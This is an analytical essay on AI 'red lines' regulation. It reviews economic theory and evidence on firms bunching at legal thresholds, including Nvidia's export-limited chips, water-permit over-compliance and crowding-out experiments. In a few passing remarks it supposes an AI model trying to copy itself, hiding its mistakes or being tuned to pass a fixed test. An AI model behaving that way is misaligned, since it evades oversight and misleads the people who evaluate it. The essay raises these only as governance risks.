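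A regulator that knows its measurements are imprecise could deliberately set the line above the level it wants, since the company will keep a margin below the line. If readings can be wrong by up to 1 and the penalty is 20, a line at 4 would bring the company down to 3. This is harder in practice. Calfee and Craswell warned that little was known about how rewording a legal standard changes courts' decisions.

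Rewards can also encourage companies to do better than a standard requires. Calfee and Craswell noted that paying companies that exceed the standard would remove the distortion, but every company would then have to go to court to collect or pay. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cheaper version. The regulator bars AI models that fail a safety threshold, pairs the rest at random and gives a premium, such as a tax credit, to the company with the better model in each pair. In the paper's theoretical model, companies aim above the threshold, and in its experiments compliance was 20% higher than under a simple minimum standard. The scheme requires the regulator to score safety on a single scale, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI model than for a respirator, one of the paper's examples.

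### Two companies building one product

Most AI products involve several companies, and a rule that binds only one of them can change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist who adapts it for customers. The two share the revenue, and both can spend money on safety. In one example, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. A legal minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone lowers it to 0.49, because the developer can spend less when the law forces the specialist to make up the shortfall. If the two split revenue equally, the paper's formulas imply that the developer stops spending on safety entirely.

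Laufer and colleagues prove that, with the cost curves they assume, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. This is an exception to the lesson that a line raises nobody's risk, and it occurs even without a safe harbour. A minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway cannot backfire. Minimums for both companies can even make both better off, since each can then rely on the other to do its part. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist doubles the product's safety.

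Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find the backfiring effect. In this model, several specialists compete, and a minimum safety level for either the provider or the specialists increases investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and to the fact that it does not directly model competition and bargaining. Strict minimums reduce profits, however, and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks, the main subject of most red-line proposals. Neither result rests on observations of real companies, so the backfiring effect is a possibility to guard against, mainly where a law bans certain uses but places no requirements on upstream developers.

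### The case for precise rules

A precise line has advantages that the table does not include. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of the two kinds of law. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to settle their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each company has to guess what they require and a judge has to decide afterwards. When people can cheaply find out how the law applies to their plans, they are more likely to follow it. A precise rule also gives them fair notice, because they can learn that an act is illegal without waiting for a trial. Enforcement is cheaper too, because a regulator can run the same test on every new model.

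Exact measurement helps most when lawmakers know where the line belongs. In the table, the vague line produced a better result than the exact one only because 5 was too lenient. If the legislature had set the line at 3, exact measurement would have given the best possible net benefit, 18, while readings wrong by up to 1 would have led the company to drop to 2, for a net benefit of 16.

Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. Lawmakers can be precise in advance without relying on a single cut-off. For example, they could publish a schedule of charges that rise with measured risk. If the charges matched the harm, the company would choose 3.

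### Motives, norms and politics

The company in the example cares only about money, but real engineers may take care because they think it right, and a rule can change how responsible they feel. Customers and competitors also have expectations that no statute mentions. Such norms may keep a firm well below a line, or they may shift until operating at the line seems normal. Firms subject to real thresholds sometimes cluster at the limit and sometimes stay well below it.

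The example also has only one kind of risk, so it leaves out a developer who complies with a new limit by moving safety staff away from risks the limit does not cover.

Finally, the example treats the line as given, although companies lobby over where it goes and how clear it is. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. The company in the example would do the same, because it keeps 32 when the line is at 5 and readings are unreliable, but would keep 33.75 under an exact line at 4.5. It could publicly support the stricter-looking rule and make more money from it, while the harm to others rose from 16 to 20.25.

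## What firms did under minimum standards and fixed thresholds

In theory, a firm that controls its conduct exactly stops at a legal limit, and one that might cross the limit by accident keeps a margin. Economists have found both patterns in records of real firms. Carmakers and French manufacturers cluster at thresholds, while American sewage works and paper mills typically discharge less than half of what their permits allow. Such records can also help show whether the firms at a limit came down to it or gradually moved up to it, which matters more for the worry about red lines.

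### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is an unusual concentration of firms, products or people just on the favourable side of a threshold. To measure it, researchers count the firms at each size and fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many firms there would have been near the threshold without the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that the curve predicts 100 firms with 49 employees and 97 with 50, but the records contain 180 and 40. There are 80 more firms than expected at 49 and 57 fewer at 50. If another 23 are missing at slightly larger sizes, the extra firms at 49 are probably ones that would have grown slightly larger without the rule.

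In this example the gap is above the threshold, so the rule held back firms that would otherwise have crossed it. If a rule instead encouraged cautious firms to move up to the limit, the gap would be below it. Firms would cluster at the limit in both cases, so the cluster alone doesn't show whether they came from above or below.

French labour law requires an employer that reaches 50 workers to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, including about 200,000 manufacturers a year. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, under which the number of firms falls by the same proportion each time size doubles. With the slope they estimated,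 firms with 80 employees should be a little over a quarter as common as firms with 40. The French counts followed this pattern except near the threshold, where there were more firms than expected just under 50 workers, a sharp drop at 50 and fewer firms than expected for some distance above it.

Firms also lingered below the threshold. Of those with 49 employees, 12% were the same size a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of firms with 52. Garicano and colleagues estimate that a firm stays at 49 until it is productive enough to justify jumping to about 59. They put the cost of crossing at about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage at the 50th employee, plus 2.3% of a yearly wage for each further employee. Even a modest cost can evidently keep many firms below a threshold when they know exactly how close they are to it.

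In the same model, a threshold can increase activity below it. The law reduces larger firms' demand for workers, which lowers wages, so small firms hire more people and earn about 7% more profit. A ban that made some AI developers buy fewer chips could likewise make chips cheaper for the others. But this effect would come from prices and would not require anyone to think that conduct below the line had become more acceptable.

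Bunching does not appear at every threshold. The French jump is less clear in payroll data than in tax data. Garicano and colleagues also cite research on Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that found little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes. They suggest that those countries may have too many overlapping thresholds, uneven enforcement or poor employment data.

### Carmakers and fuel economy

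The US gas guzzler tax rises in steps as fuel economy falls. A carmaker pays nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon but $1,000 on one rated at 22.4, though the two use almost the same amount of fuel. Fuel economy labels also have steps, because the government rounds the ratings shown to buyers to whole numbers. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers manipulated ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment under both policies.

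These carmakers were at least improving the rating that the government wanted to improve, but in Japan carmakers changed the weight of their cars instead. Japanese rules set an easier fuel-economy target for heavier cars, and the target drops at fixed weights, 250 kilograms apart under the older standard and mostly 120 apart under the newer one. A carmaker whose model is slightly too light for the next category can therefore add weight instead of saving fuel.

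In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) studied all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 and found more models than expected at the weights where the fuel-economy target became easier. They estimate that carmakers made 10% of models heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the loss at $1 billion a year, based on the value of lives lost. Their data count models rather than sales, so they do not show what share of the cars on Japanese roads became heavier.

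The weight categories existed because a single target would have required far more of large cars than of small ones. Ito and Sallee found in simulations that the weight-based rule was more efficient than a uniform rule if companies could not trade credits with one another, though the weight companies added to their cars offset part of that benefit. Trading did better than weight categories because it spread the cost of compliance more evenly without rewarding companies for making heavier cars.

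The European Union set a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, to take full effect in 2015. According to Reynaert's research brief, the aim was to reduce emissions by 18%. Using data from 1998 to 2011, Reynaert (2021) found in *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* that manufacturers lowered their official ratings by 14%, well before the deadline. They did this by improving technology and gaming the emission tests, and hardly at all by selling smaller cars. Real emissions fell by less than the ratings, and the standard missed its target.

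The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Manufacturers could therefore report steady progress towards the limit while fuel use on the road improved much less. A better test would have made compliance more expensive, but Reynaert calculated in a 2020 working paper that the extra cut in emissions would have been worth the cost. The same analysis found that the policy, as manufacturers carried it out, did more harm than good.

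### Plants that discharge far less than their permits allow

Under the US Clean Water Act, factories and sewage works need permits that cap how much pollution they may release into rivers. One capped pollutant is organic waste, which regulators measure by its biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen bacteria use to break it down. Sushenjit Bandyopadhyay and John Horowitz collected monthly reports on this waste from 2,530 plants between 1992 and 1999. In their paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Beyond Compliance* (2001), they report that the plants discharged at 40% of the permitted concentration on average, and that the typical monthly figure was 31%.

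Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz doubted that lenient permits explained why plants cleaned more than the law required, because cleaning up was expensive. An earlier estimate for paper mills had put the cost of removing one more ton of organic waste at $13,000. They also considered whether the only equipment available cleaned more than the law required, whether controls on a second pollutant also reduced this one, and whether managers expected stricter limits. Managers might also have falsified their reports, though the penalties for that were severe. Attracting environmentally minded customers was not the reason, because most of the plants were publicly owned.

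Plants discharge less than their permits allow partly because their discharges vary. Sewage treatment relies on living microorganisms, which a cold week or an unusual load can upset, so a plant that aimed for exactly its permitted limit would often exceed it. If plants leave a margin for such accidents, those with more variable discharges should pollute less in a typical month. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz found this pattern among sewage works with limits of 30 and 45 milligrams per litre, but not among those with a limit of 20, and they could not explain why.

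Variation in discharges explains less than half of the margin. *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution* (Horowitz, 2001) predicted that plants with perfectly steady discharges would still release only about 60% of what their permits allow. The median plant had less than a 1% probability of violating its permit. *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?* (Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz, 2006) found that violations were less likely in richer communities, and Horowitz attributes much of the remaining margin to pressure from neighbours. That pressure was not present everywhere. Between 10% and 25% of plants kept no margin, and small plants in poorer places were more likely to violate their permits.

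Horowitz also expected the margin to disappear if plants could trade permits. A plant that exceeded its allowance one month could buy spare permits from a plant that had stayed below its own, so an accidental excess would no longer be a violation and every plant could pollute up to its full allowance on average.

### Fines, inspections and the size of the margin

Fear of enforcement also affects plants that are well below their limits. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) followed 251 large paper mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. In an average month, about 1% of the mills were in violation. Regulators imposed only 39 relevant fines in that period, averaging about $32,700, so most mills learned about enforcement from what happened to others.

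In the year after a state fined one mill, the other mills there cut their discharges of organic waste by about 6% and of suspended solids by about 8%. Mills at every level of pollution responded, including those already far below their limits, but the dirtier ones responded more. For suspended solids, mills near the top of the range cut more than two and a half times as much as those near the bottom, although even the dirtier mills were normally within their permits.

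Shimshack and Ward examined why compliant mills reacted to fines on other mills. Even mills with generally low discharges could exceed their limits by accident. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills that typically discharged less than half of what they were allowed. Mills at greater risk of such accidents responded more strongly to fines elsewhere. The fall in suspended solids may have been at least partly a side effect of reducing organic waste, because the same treatment removes both pollutants. These results help explain why the margin grew and shrank with enforcement, but Shimshack and Ward did not try to explain why it was so large.

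The margin below the limit can shrink when regulators monitor less. In *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution*, Chakraborti studied 264 large municipal plants in Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Virginia after a 70% drop in the monitoring of river water. The affected plants increased their discharges of organic waste by 18% to 39% relative to the others. Of the water studies, this one comes closest to showing firms moving up towards a limit. The increase followed weaker monitoring, with no new limit involved.

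Slightly tougher enforcement also does not always get better results. *Certainty of Punishment*, which covers manufacturers with Clean Water Act permits from 1995 to 2001, reports that more certain or more severe penalties reduced pollution where enforcement was already strong but could be counterproductive where it was weak.

Fear of punishment can also lead companies to over-comply on paperwork rather than on pollution itself. In the same Environmental Law Institute volume, Leisha DeHart-Davis and Barry Bozeman surveyed more than 500 companies that had to apply for new air-pollution permits in the 1990s. The requirements were unclear, and executives risked criminal charges for false statements. Companies that used consultants or had more contact with regulators spent more on their applications, which DeHart-Davis and Bozeman treat as a sign of probable over-compliance. The extra effort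 went into documents and did not necessarily make the air cleaner.

A threshold can lead to a large improvement if a company can escape a burdensome rule by doing far better than the rule requires. The volume gives the example of Conoco, which spent $560,000 on equipment that cut emissions from 16 gas wells almost to zero. The wells no longer needed air-pollution permits, and the company saved over $2 million in compliance costs.

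### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest case of bunching in AI concerns hardware. On 7 October 2022 the US government introduced licence requirements for exporting advanced AI chips to China. They applied to chips that passed two thresholds. One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The other was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

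Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold the A100, which scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, the company confirmed it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400. A spokesperson said the chip met the government's "clear test" for exports. In 2023 Nvidia made the same change to its newer and much faster H100 and called the result the H800.

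| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | US rule on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |

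The H800 had more than three times the threshold score for processing, but Nvidia could sell it freely because the rule restricted only chips that met both the processing and link-speed thresholds. The slower links turned out to be tolerable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using training software its engineers had designed to make the most of the chips.

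In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange test, so a processing score of 4,800 alone required a licence. It also added lower thresholds for chips that fit a lot of processing power into a small area, including one at a score of 2,400. That December the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Nvidia restored the fast links, which the rule no longer counted, and gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100, which helps when a trained model is answering users. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, but in July it said it would start granting them.

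Nvidia behaved much like the French employers. It could set its chips' specifications exactly, small changes kept a large market open, and it told customers and the press that the products complied. But its best chips were above the threshold, and without the rule it would have gone on selling them to China, so even the A800 was a step down. Definitions matter to people who write red lines because the government used two measurements as proxies for the ability to train powerful AI, and Nvidia reduced the one its customers could most easily do without.

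### Training compute

No published study shows that AI developers keep training runs just under a legal threshold. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26, as did a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU threshold, more than one would expect if developers were avoiding it. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024, shortly after the EU adopted its Act.

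Some models do fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, but the company was short of advanced chips, so it had good reason to economise regardless of European law.

The lack of evidence does not rule out bunching. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more. When Garicano and colleagues added large measurement errors to their theoretical distribution of firms, the threshold's effect became almost impossible to see. They had hundreds of thousands of firms to count, while researchers have only a few dozen models near 10^25. An internal document in which a developer planned a run to stay under the limit would be more convincing than a count of models, but none is publicly known.

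Developers also have less reason to bunch below the 10^25 threshold than Nvidia had to bunch below its limit. A company that crosses 10^25 has to evaluate its model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but it may still sell the model, and the leading companies already do some of this work. Nvidia would lose customers if it crossed its threshold, unless the government granted a licence. Bunching on compute is more likely among smaller companies, because the cost of the additional duties would take up a larger share of their budgets.

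### Which pattern AI red lines resemble

Firms tend to bunch at a threshold when they control the measured quantity exactly and a small change in it brings a large benefit. For example, a French employer can count its staff, and a chip designer can choose the speed of a link. They tend to keep a margin when the quantity varies in ways they cannot fully control and a violation is likely to have consequences. The sewage works in richer towns suggest that these consequences need not be legal.

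Red lines on uses are closer to the first group. A government does not delegate nuclear launch authority by accident, so it doesn't need to leave room for error. It could comply by adding a human approval at the last step and automating everything before it, much as Nvidia changed one specification and left the rest alone. Researchers would find this hard to detect because they can't express the distance between such a system and the red line as a number.

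Red lines on behaviours look more like the water permits. A model that has not tried to copy itself in a thousand tests may still try in the next one. A developer that faced a heavy penalty for a single episode would have a reason to leave a wide safety margin, for example by restricting the model's access to its own files. But the paper mills responded to fines they could see, and no international body yet inspects or fines AI developers. If regulators relied on one fixed test, developers could also do what Europe's carmakers did and improve the test result more than the product.

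The EU's existing prohibitions combine vague boundaries with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which in theory encourages caution. Judging by the air-permit survey, some of that caution will consist of legal advice and paperwork, so regulators will need to check whether companies have changed their systems.

None of these studies found firms moving up to a limit because the law had set it there, but they are not a strong test of that worry about red lines. The American plants all had permits when the data began, so the records cannot show how the plants would have behaved without a limit. Horowitz wondered whether managers used the permitted level as a benchmark when they told the community they were doing a good job, but had no data on this. To test this worry for AI, researchers would need a record of what developers did before a red line took effect, such as how much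 staff time and computing power they devoted to risks the line does not cover.

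## How explicit rules change people's sense of responsibility

Employees may be careful out of conscience, professional pride or loyalty to colleagues, as well as fear of a penalty, and a new rule can weaken the first three motives. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out. If AI red lines had this effect, an engineer who used to ask whether a model was safe to release might ask only whether anyone had prohibited it, and might test it less thoroughly.

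Psychologists explain the shift by how people interpret a situation. Weber, Kopelman and Messick, in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, suggest that people whose own interest conflicts with the group's ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A rule with a penalty can change the answer by making a moral choice look like a question of what is allowed or whether breaking the rule is worth the penalty. *Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013) summarises other possible causes from a 2012 research survey by Bowles and Polania-Reyes. People may infer something bad about whoever imposed a rule, for instance that a manager distrusts them. They may also resent losing the freedom to choose, and incentives may gradually change what they value.

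The main risk of a red line is that it weakens people's sense of responsibility for conduct it doesn't prohibit. If a ban on self-replicating AI made engineers feel less strongly about self-replication, the penalty would still deter them. But if they stopped feeling responsible for a risk outside the ban, such as a model that hides its mistakes, no penalty would stop them from neglecting it. The best-known experiments test whether penalizing an act weakens people's own motive to avoid it, so they bear on red lines only indirectly. Experiments that require a minimum effort are more relevant because any effort above the minimum is voluntary.

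### Fines for late parents and polluting managers

For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. A babysitter would have cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The other four never had one.

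| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine at six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled at the childcare centres that fined parents for them, and they did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. One is that parents at first saw the teacher who stayed late as doing them a kindness they should not abuse. The fine may then have led them to see the extra childcare as a service they could buy, and they may have kept seeing it that way after the fine was removed.

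The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen to them, rather than their conscience. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they came late, so parents who were late too often risked an unknown consequence, perhaps losing the child's place. When the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels, parents concluded that this was the worst that could happen. AI developers could draw a similar conclusion from a list of red lines. A developer that does not know how regulators would react to a deceptive model has some reason to be careful. If the regulators then publish five prohibitions and nothing else, the developer may infer that they will ignore everything outside the list. Governments could prevent that inference by announcing that other duties still apply and enforcing one of them, but this would help less if the list had already changed what engineers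 consider their responsibility.

The Haifa daycare fine was small, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Red lines are supposed to carry heavy penalties, so few developers would treat the penalty as a fee for crossing one. Parents who came up to ten minutes late paid nothing, which makes them a better comparison for conduct just short of a red line. But the published figures count late pickups without giving their length, so they do not show whether parents began to feel entitled to the ten free minutes.

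Later tests of the day-care result have been mixed. *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?* (Kim, 2023) describes two of them. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues got contrary results in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, but they asked people online to imagine how late they would be, which is weaker evidence than real lateness. In a laboratory test by Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, fines reduced effort among participants who were inclined to consider other people's interests. A French city that fined late parents did not see the increase in lateness found in Haifa. The city had explained that lateness burdened staff, and it scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income. It could also exclude a child, so parents had no reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen.

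Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999) tested more directly whether penalties change how people see a decision. Participants played managers in a polluting industry that had agreed to limit its emissions. Those who faced a weak system of inspections and fines cooperated less than those who faced none. They were also more likely to describe the choice as a business decision, while those without sanctions more often saw it as an ethical one. In a further study, the strength of the sanction affected cooperation mainly among people who saw the choice as a business decision.

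A strong sanction can therefore make up for the loss of the moral motive, but a weak one may remove that motive without giving people much other reason to comply. An international red line with no inspectors would resemble the weak system. The comparison is imperfect because the participants in these studies faced sanctions for the harmful conduct itself and were only playing the role of factory managers.

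### Minimum requirements that reduce effort

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports the closest laboratory match to a minimum standard that makes people behave worse. One player, the agent, starts with 120 points and can give any number of them to another player, the principal, who receives double. Before the agent chooses, the principal decides whether to require a minimum gift. A selfish agent gives nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should impose the minimum.

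In one version of the experiment, the principal could require agents to give at least 10 points. Agents gave 17.5 points on average when the principal imposed this minimum and 23 when the principal left them free. Most agents who reacted badly said afterwards that they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust. With a higher minimum, the average loss was no longer statistically significant, because the larger compulsory gift made up for more of the lost goodwill.

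Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the loss to the principal. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) ran four repetitions with 476 participants. Many agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but the principal was usually not significantly worse off. Kessler and Leider found the same pattern in other attempts, where many agents gave the bare minimum under control but more when they were free. One of those attempts measured a drop of 5.3 points, almost the same as the original 5.5, but it had only 30 agents in each group and may have been too small to confirm the effect. The resentment is well established, but imposing a minimum usually does not leave the principal worse off.

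Kessler and Leider had participants play a similar game 20 times, changing roles and partners, to find out when imposing a minimum hurts the principal. Before each round, the two players could make a non-binding agreement that the agent would give 40 points, which would leave them with equal earnings. The principal could then impose a minimum of only 4. The minimum backfired only when the players had agreed on the 40 points, the minimum was too low to compel much effort, one player imposed it and it bound only the other, and the agent did not use such minimums when playing the principal. When both players had to consent to the minimum, principals did better with it than without it.

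A red line resembles the 4-point minimum because it usually lies far below what careful developers already do. Developers with no norm of doing more than the rule requires would have little goodwill to lose, so any crowding out should be greatest at the most careful companies. In *Legitimacy of control*, agents reacted less badly when a minimum was not aimed at them or when it protected what the principal already owned. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* likewise reports smaller losses when control comes through impersonal rules. A law that binds every developer is impersonal in this sense, but a ban that follows one company's scandal may look like an accusation.

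Laboratory games also exaggerate how much people notice the way others treat them, because participants have almost nothing else to think about. In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in data from nearly 3,000 households, and found little support for it.

### Laws that express what people expect of one another

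Legal scholars have long argued that a rule can also strengthen people's sense of duty. In his expressive theory of law, Cass Sunstein proposed in 1996 that lawmakers use laws to make statements about right and wrong as well as to control behaviour. Richard McAdams puts more emphasis on information and coordination. After a smoking ban, for example, a diner may feel entitled to ask a stranger to put out a cigarette, and the stranger, expecting this, may not light one, even with no inspector present. On this view, a treaty against letting AI launch nuclear weapons could make officials more suspicious of AI elsewhere in the chain of command, even where the treaty permits it.

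Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova tested part of this idea in 2008. Participants in their experiment could keep money or contribute it to a shared fund that benefited the whole group. The researchers varied the stated minimum contribution but kept the financial incentives for an extra contribution the same. People contributed more when the stated minimum was higher. Raising the minimum partway through temporarily increased contributions, but the obligation alone could not sustain cooperation.

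This offers some support for red lines, because an obligation affected people's behavior beyond the effect of the money attached to it. But the response depended on how much the obligation required. A short list of extreme prohibitions requires very little of most developers, so it may do little to encourage careful work on other risks. Adding a broader duty to reduce risk would make better use of the same effect.

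Kim examined how an official limit affects observers' moral judgement. More than 2,300 Americans read about an invented pollutant, malzene, which causes asthma. Some learned that the government had limited how much each company could emit, others that it had taxed emissions, and others that it had created a market in permits. They then judged a company that emitted malzene while following the rules. Of those who had read about the limit, 44% considered the company morally bad, compared with 58% for the tax and 65% for the permit market.

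Kim attributes the difference to permission, since a limit expressly allows emissions below it, while a tax charges companies for every ton. But participants rated malzene pollution about equally bad under all three policies, and those who read about the limit were more likely than those who read about the tax to think the government considered the pollution immoral. People can apparently think a rule condemns some conduct and still excuse a company that stays just inside it, much as those worried about red lines would expect.

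A fourth group in the experiment read that malzene was unregulated, but Kim did not ask this group to judge the company. The results therefore show that a company looks better under a limit than under a tax, but not whether it looks better than it would with no rule. The malzene limit also gave companies an allowance they could use up, whereas a ban on self-replicating AI grants no allowance. Observers may see less permission in an absolute prohibition, although a company could still try to persuade them that the prohibition implies permission.

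Much newer survey evidence shows that enforcement can reduce people's willingness to do things they otherwise accept. For *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) asked 3,306 Germans about personal changes such as keeping the living room no warmer than 21°C. 63% agreed to this limit when the government only recommended it, but only 25% did when the government enforced it. For each of the five climate measures in the survey, the best predictor of a negative reaction was feeling that enforcement restricted one's freedom. People who described themselves as more altruistic were more willing to act voluntarily and reacted more strongly against compulsion, perhaps because they had more goodwill to lose.

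Among people who strongly believed that masks or travel limits worked against Covid, however, agreement with these measures was higher when the government enforced them. The survey cannot show that this belief caused the difference, since people who dislike a rule may persuade themselves that it is useless. But Schmelz and Bowles discuss a plausible reason why enforcement might help. Many people will contribute to a common good if they expect others to do so, and enforcement reassures them that nobody will take advantage. AI developers who fear losing ground to reckless competitors are in a similar position, so a credible ban that applied to all of them could make it easier to be careful.

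### Compliance and integrity inside companies

Employees usually encounter a law through a training course, a code of conduct or an investigation. In a 2018 survey that Chui and Grieder (2019) cite, 54% of employees worldwide reported that their employers had internal systems to investigate and discipline ethical violations. How a company presents these systems may affect its employees more than the wording of the underlying law does.

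In *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994), Lynn Paine, a professor at Harvard Business School, distinguished two approaches to business ethics. A compliance programme, typically designed by lawyers, aims to prevent illegal conduct through rules, monitoring and punishment. An integrity programme asks managers to apply a set of values to ordinary decisions, such as how they set sales targets, and to take responsibility for choices that no rule settles. Paine thought that managers who equated ethics with obeying the law were accepting "moral mediocrity". The article discusses Sears, an American retailer whose car-repair centres faced complaints in the early 1990s about selling customers unnecessary work. Sears had pressed staff to sell through quotas and incentives, and a longer list of forbidden sales tactics would not have removed that pressure.

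Paine relied on case studies, which cannot show how the same companies would have done under the other approach. In 1999 Linda Treviño, Gary Weaver and colleagues published a survey of more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies. Employees reported less unethical conduct and more willingness to raise problems where they saw the ethics programme as based on values. Results were worse where employees thought the programme existed mainly to protect top management from blame. These are correlations, and may arise because good companies run better programmes. Employees could also see a programme as based on both values and rules, and such programmes did well, so the survey does not treat the two as opposites.

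Research on accounting compares precise and imprecise rules more directly. American standards once required companies to record a lease on the balance sheet if, for example, it covered at least 75% of the asset's life, so some companies wrote leases that fell just short. In 2011 Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis asked experienced finance chiefs how they would classify a lease when they had a reason to keep it off the balance sheet. Those who applied a less precise standard were less likely to keep it off than those who applied a precise one. A strong audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, restrained finance chiefs using the precise standard.

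This is good evidence that experienced professionals use a precise boundary as an excuse. It is less clear that the imprecise standard made them feel more responsible. They may just have worried that regulators would second-guess them, as economists expect when a standard is vague and the penalties are serious. The distinction matters to regulators because that worry fades when nobody checks.

Vagueness can also help people avoid responsibility, as Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules for it, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a dial to a general goal between accuracy and profit, no more than 16%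 were. Writing "report the wrong number" is more uncomfortable than turning a dial towards profit. A vague duty of care could let an AI company's executives avoid responsibility in a similar way, by telling their staff to be both safe and fast and leaving someone else to make the trade-off.

### AI laboratories and governments

None of these experiments involved AI developers or diplomats. A parent decides alone whether to hurry to the day-care centre, while a large company's decision to release a model depends on budgets, lawyers and committees. An engineer's feelings about a new treaty will rarely change that decision. Those feelings matter more in work that managers cannot easily specify or check, such as investigating a strange test result or insisting on another week of testing. AI developers rely on this work to find dangers that nobody has thought to prohibit.

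The studies of companies are therefore a better guide than the games. If managers turn a list of red lines into a checklist and reward teams for completing it, staff may well give less attention to everything else, though lost motivation would be only part of the reason. A company could avoid much of this by telling teams that the list is only the start of their job and promoting people who find problems beyond it. The repetitions of the minimum-effort game suggest that any loss would be modest on average. But averages may be misleading here, because a few unusually conscientious people can do a large share of a laboratory's safety work.

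Researchers could test whether explicit prohibitions make people feel less responsible for other faults, and they needn't wait for a treaty to do it. They could have two groups of experienced engineers review the same AI system, give only one group a list of prohibited behaviours, and count the unlisted faults each group reported. A third group could receive the list and a general duty to report anything dangerous. If the group with only the list reported fewer unlisted faults, researchers could ask whether its members had felt less responsible or had just spent their time on the listed items.

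The findings are harder to apply to governments, which have no single conscience to crowd out. Treaties usually bind all parties in the same way, so they lack the one-sidedness that made the minimum backfire in Kessler and Leider's game. Governments that negotiate over weapons also distrust one another already and expect inspections, so they are unlikely to take a demand for controls as a new sign of distrust. But the officials who carry out a treaty are individuals, and a military lawyer who objects to an AI targeting system may find it harder to hold out once colleagues can point to a treaty that bans only AI launch decisions. Taboos between states can have the opposite effect, making officials reluctant to use weapons that no treaty forbids.

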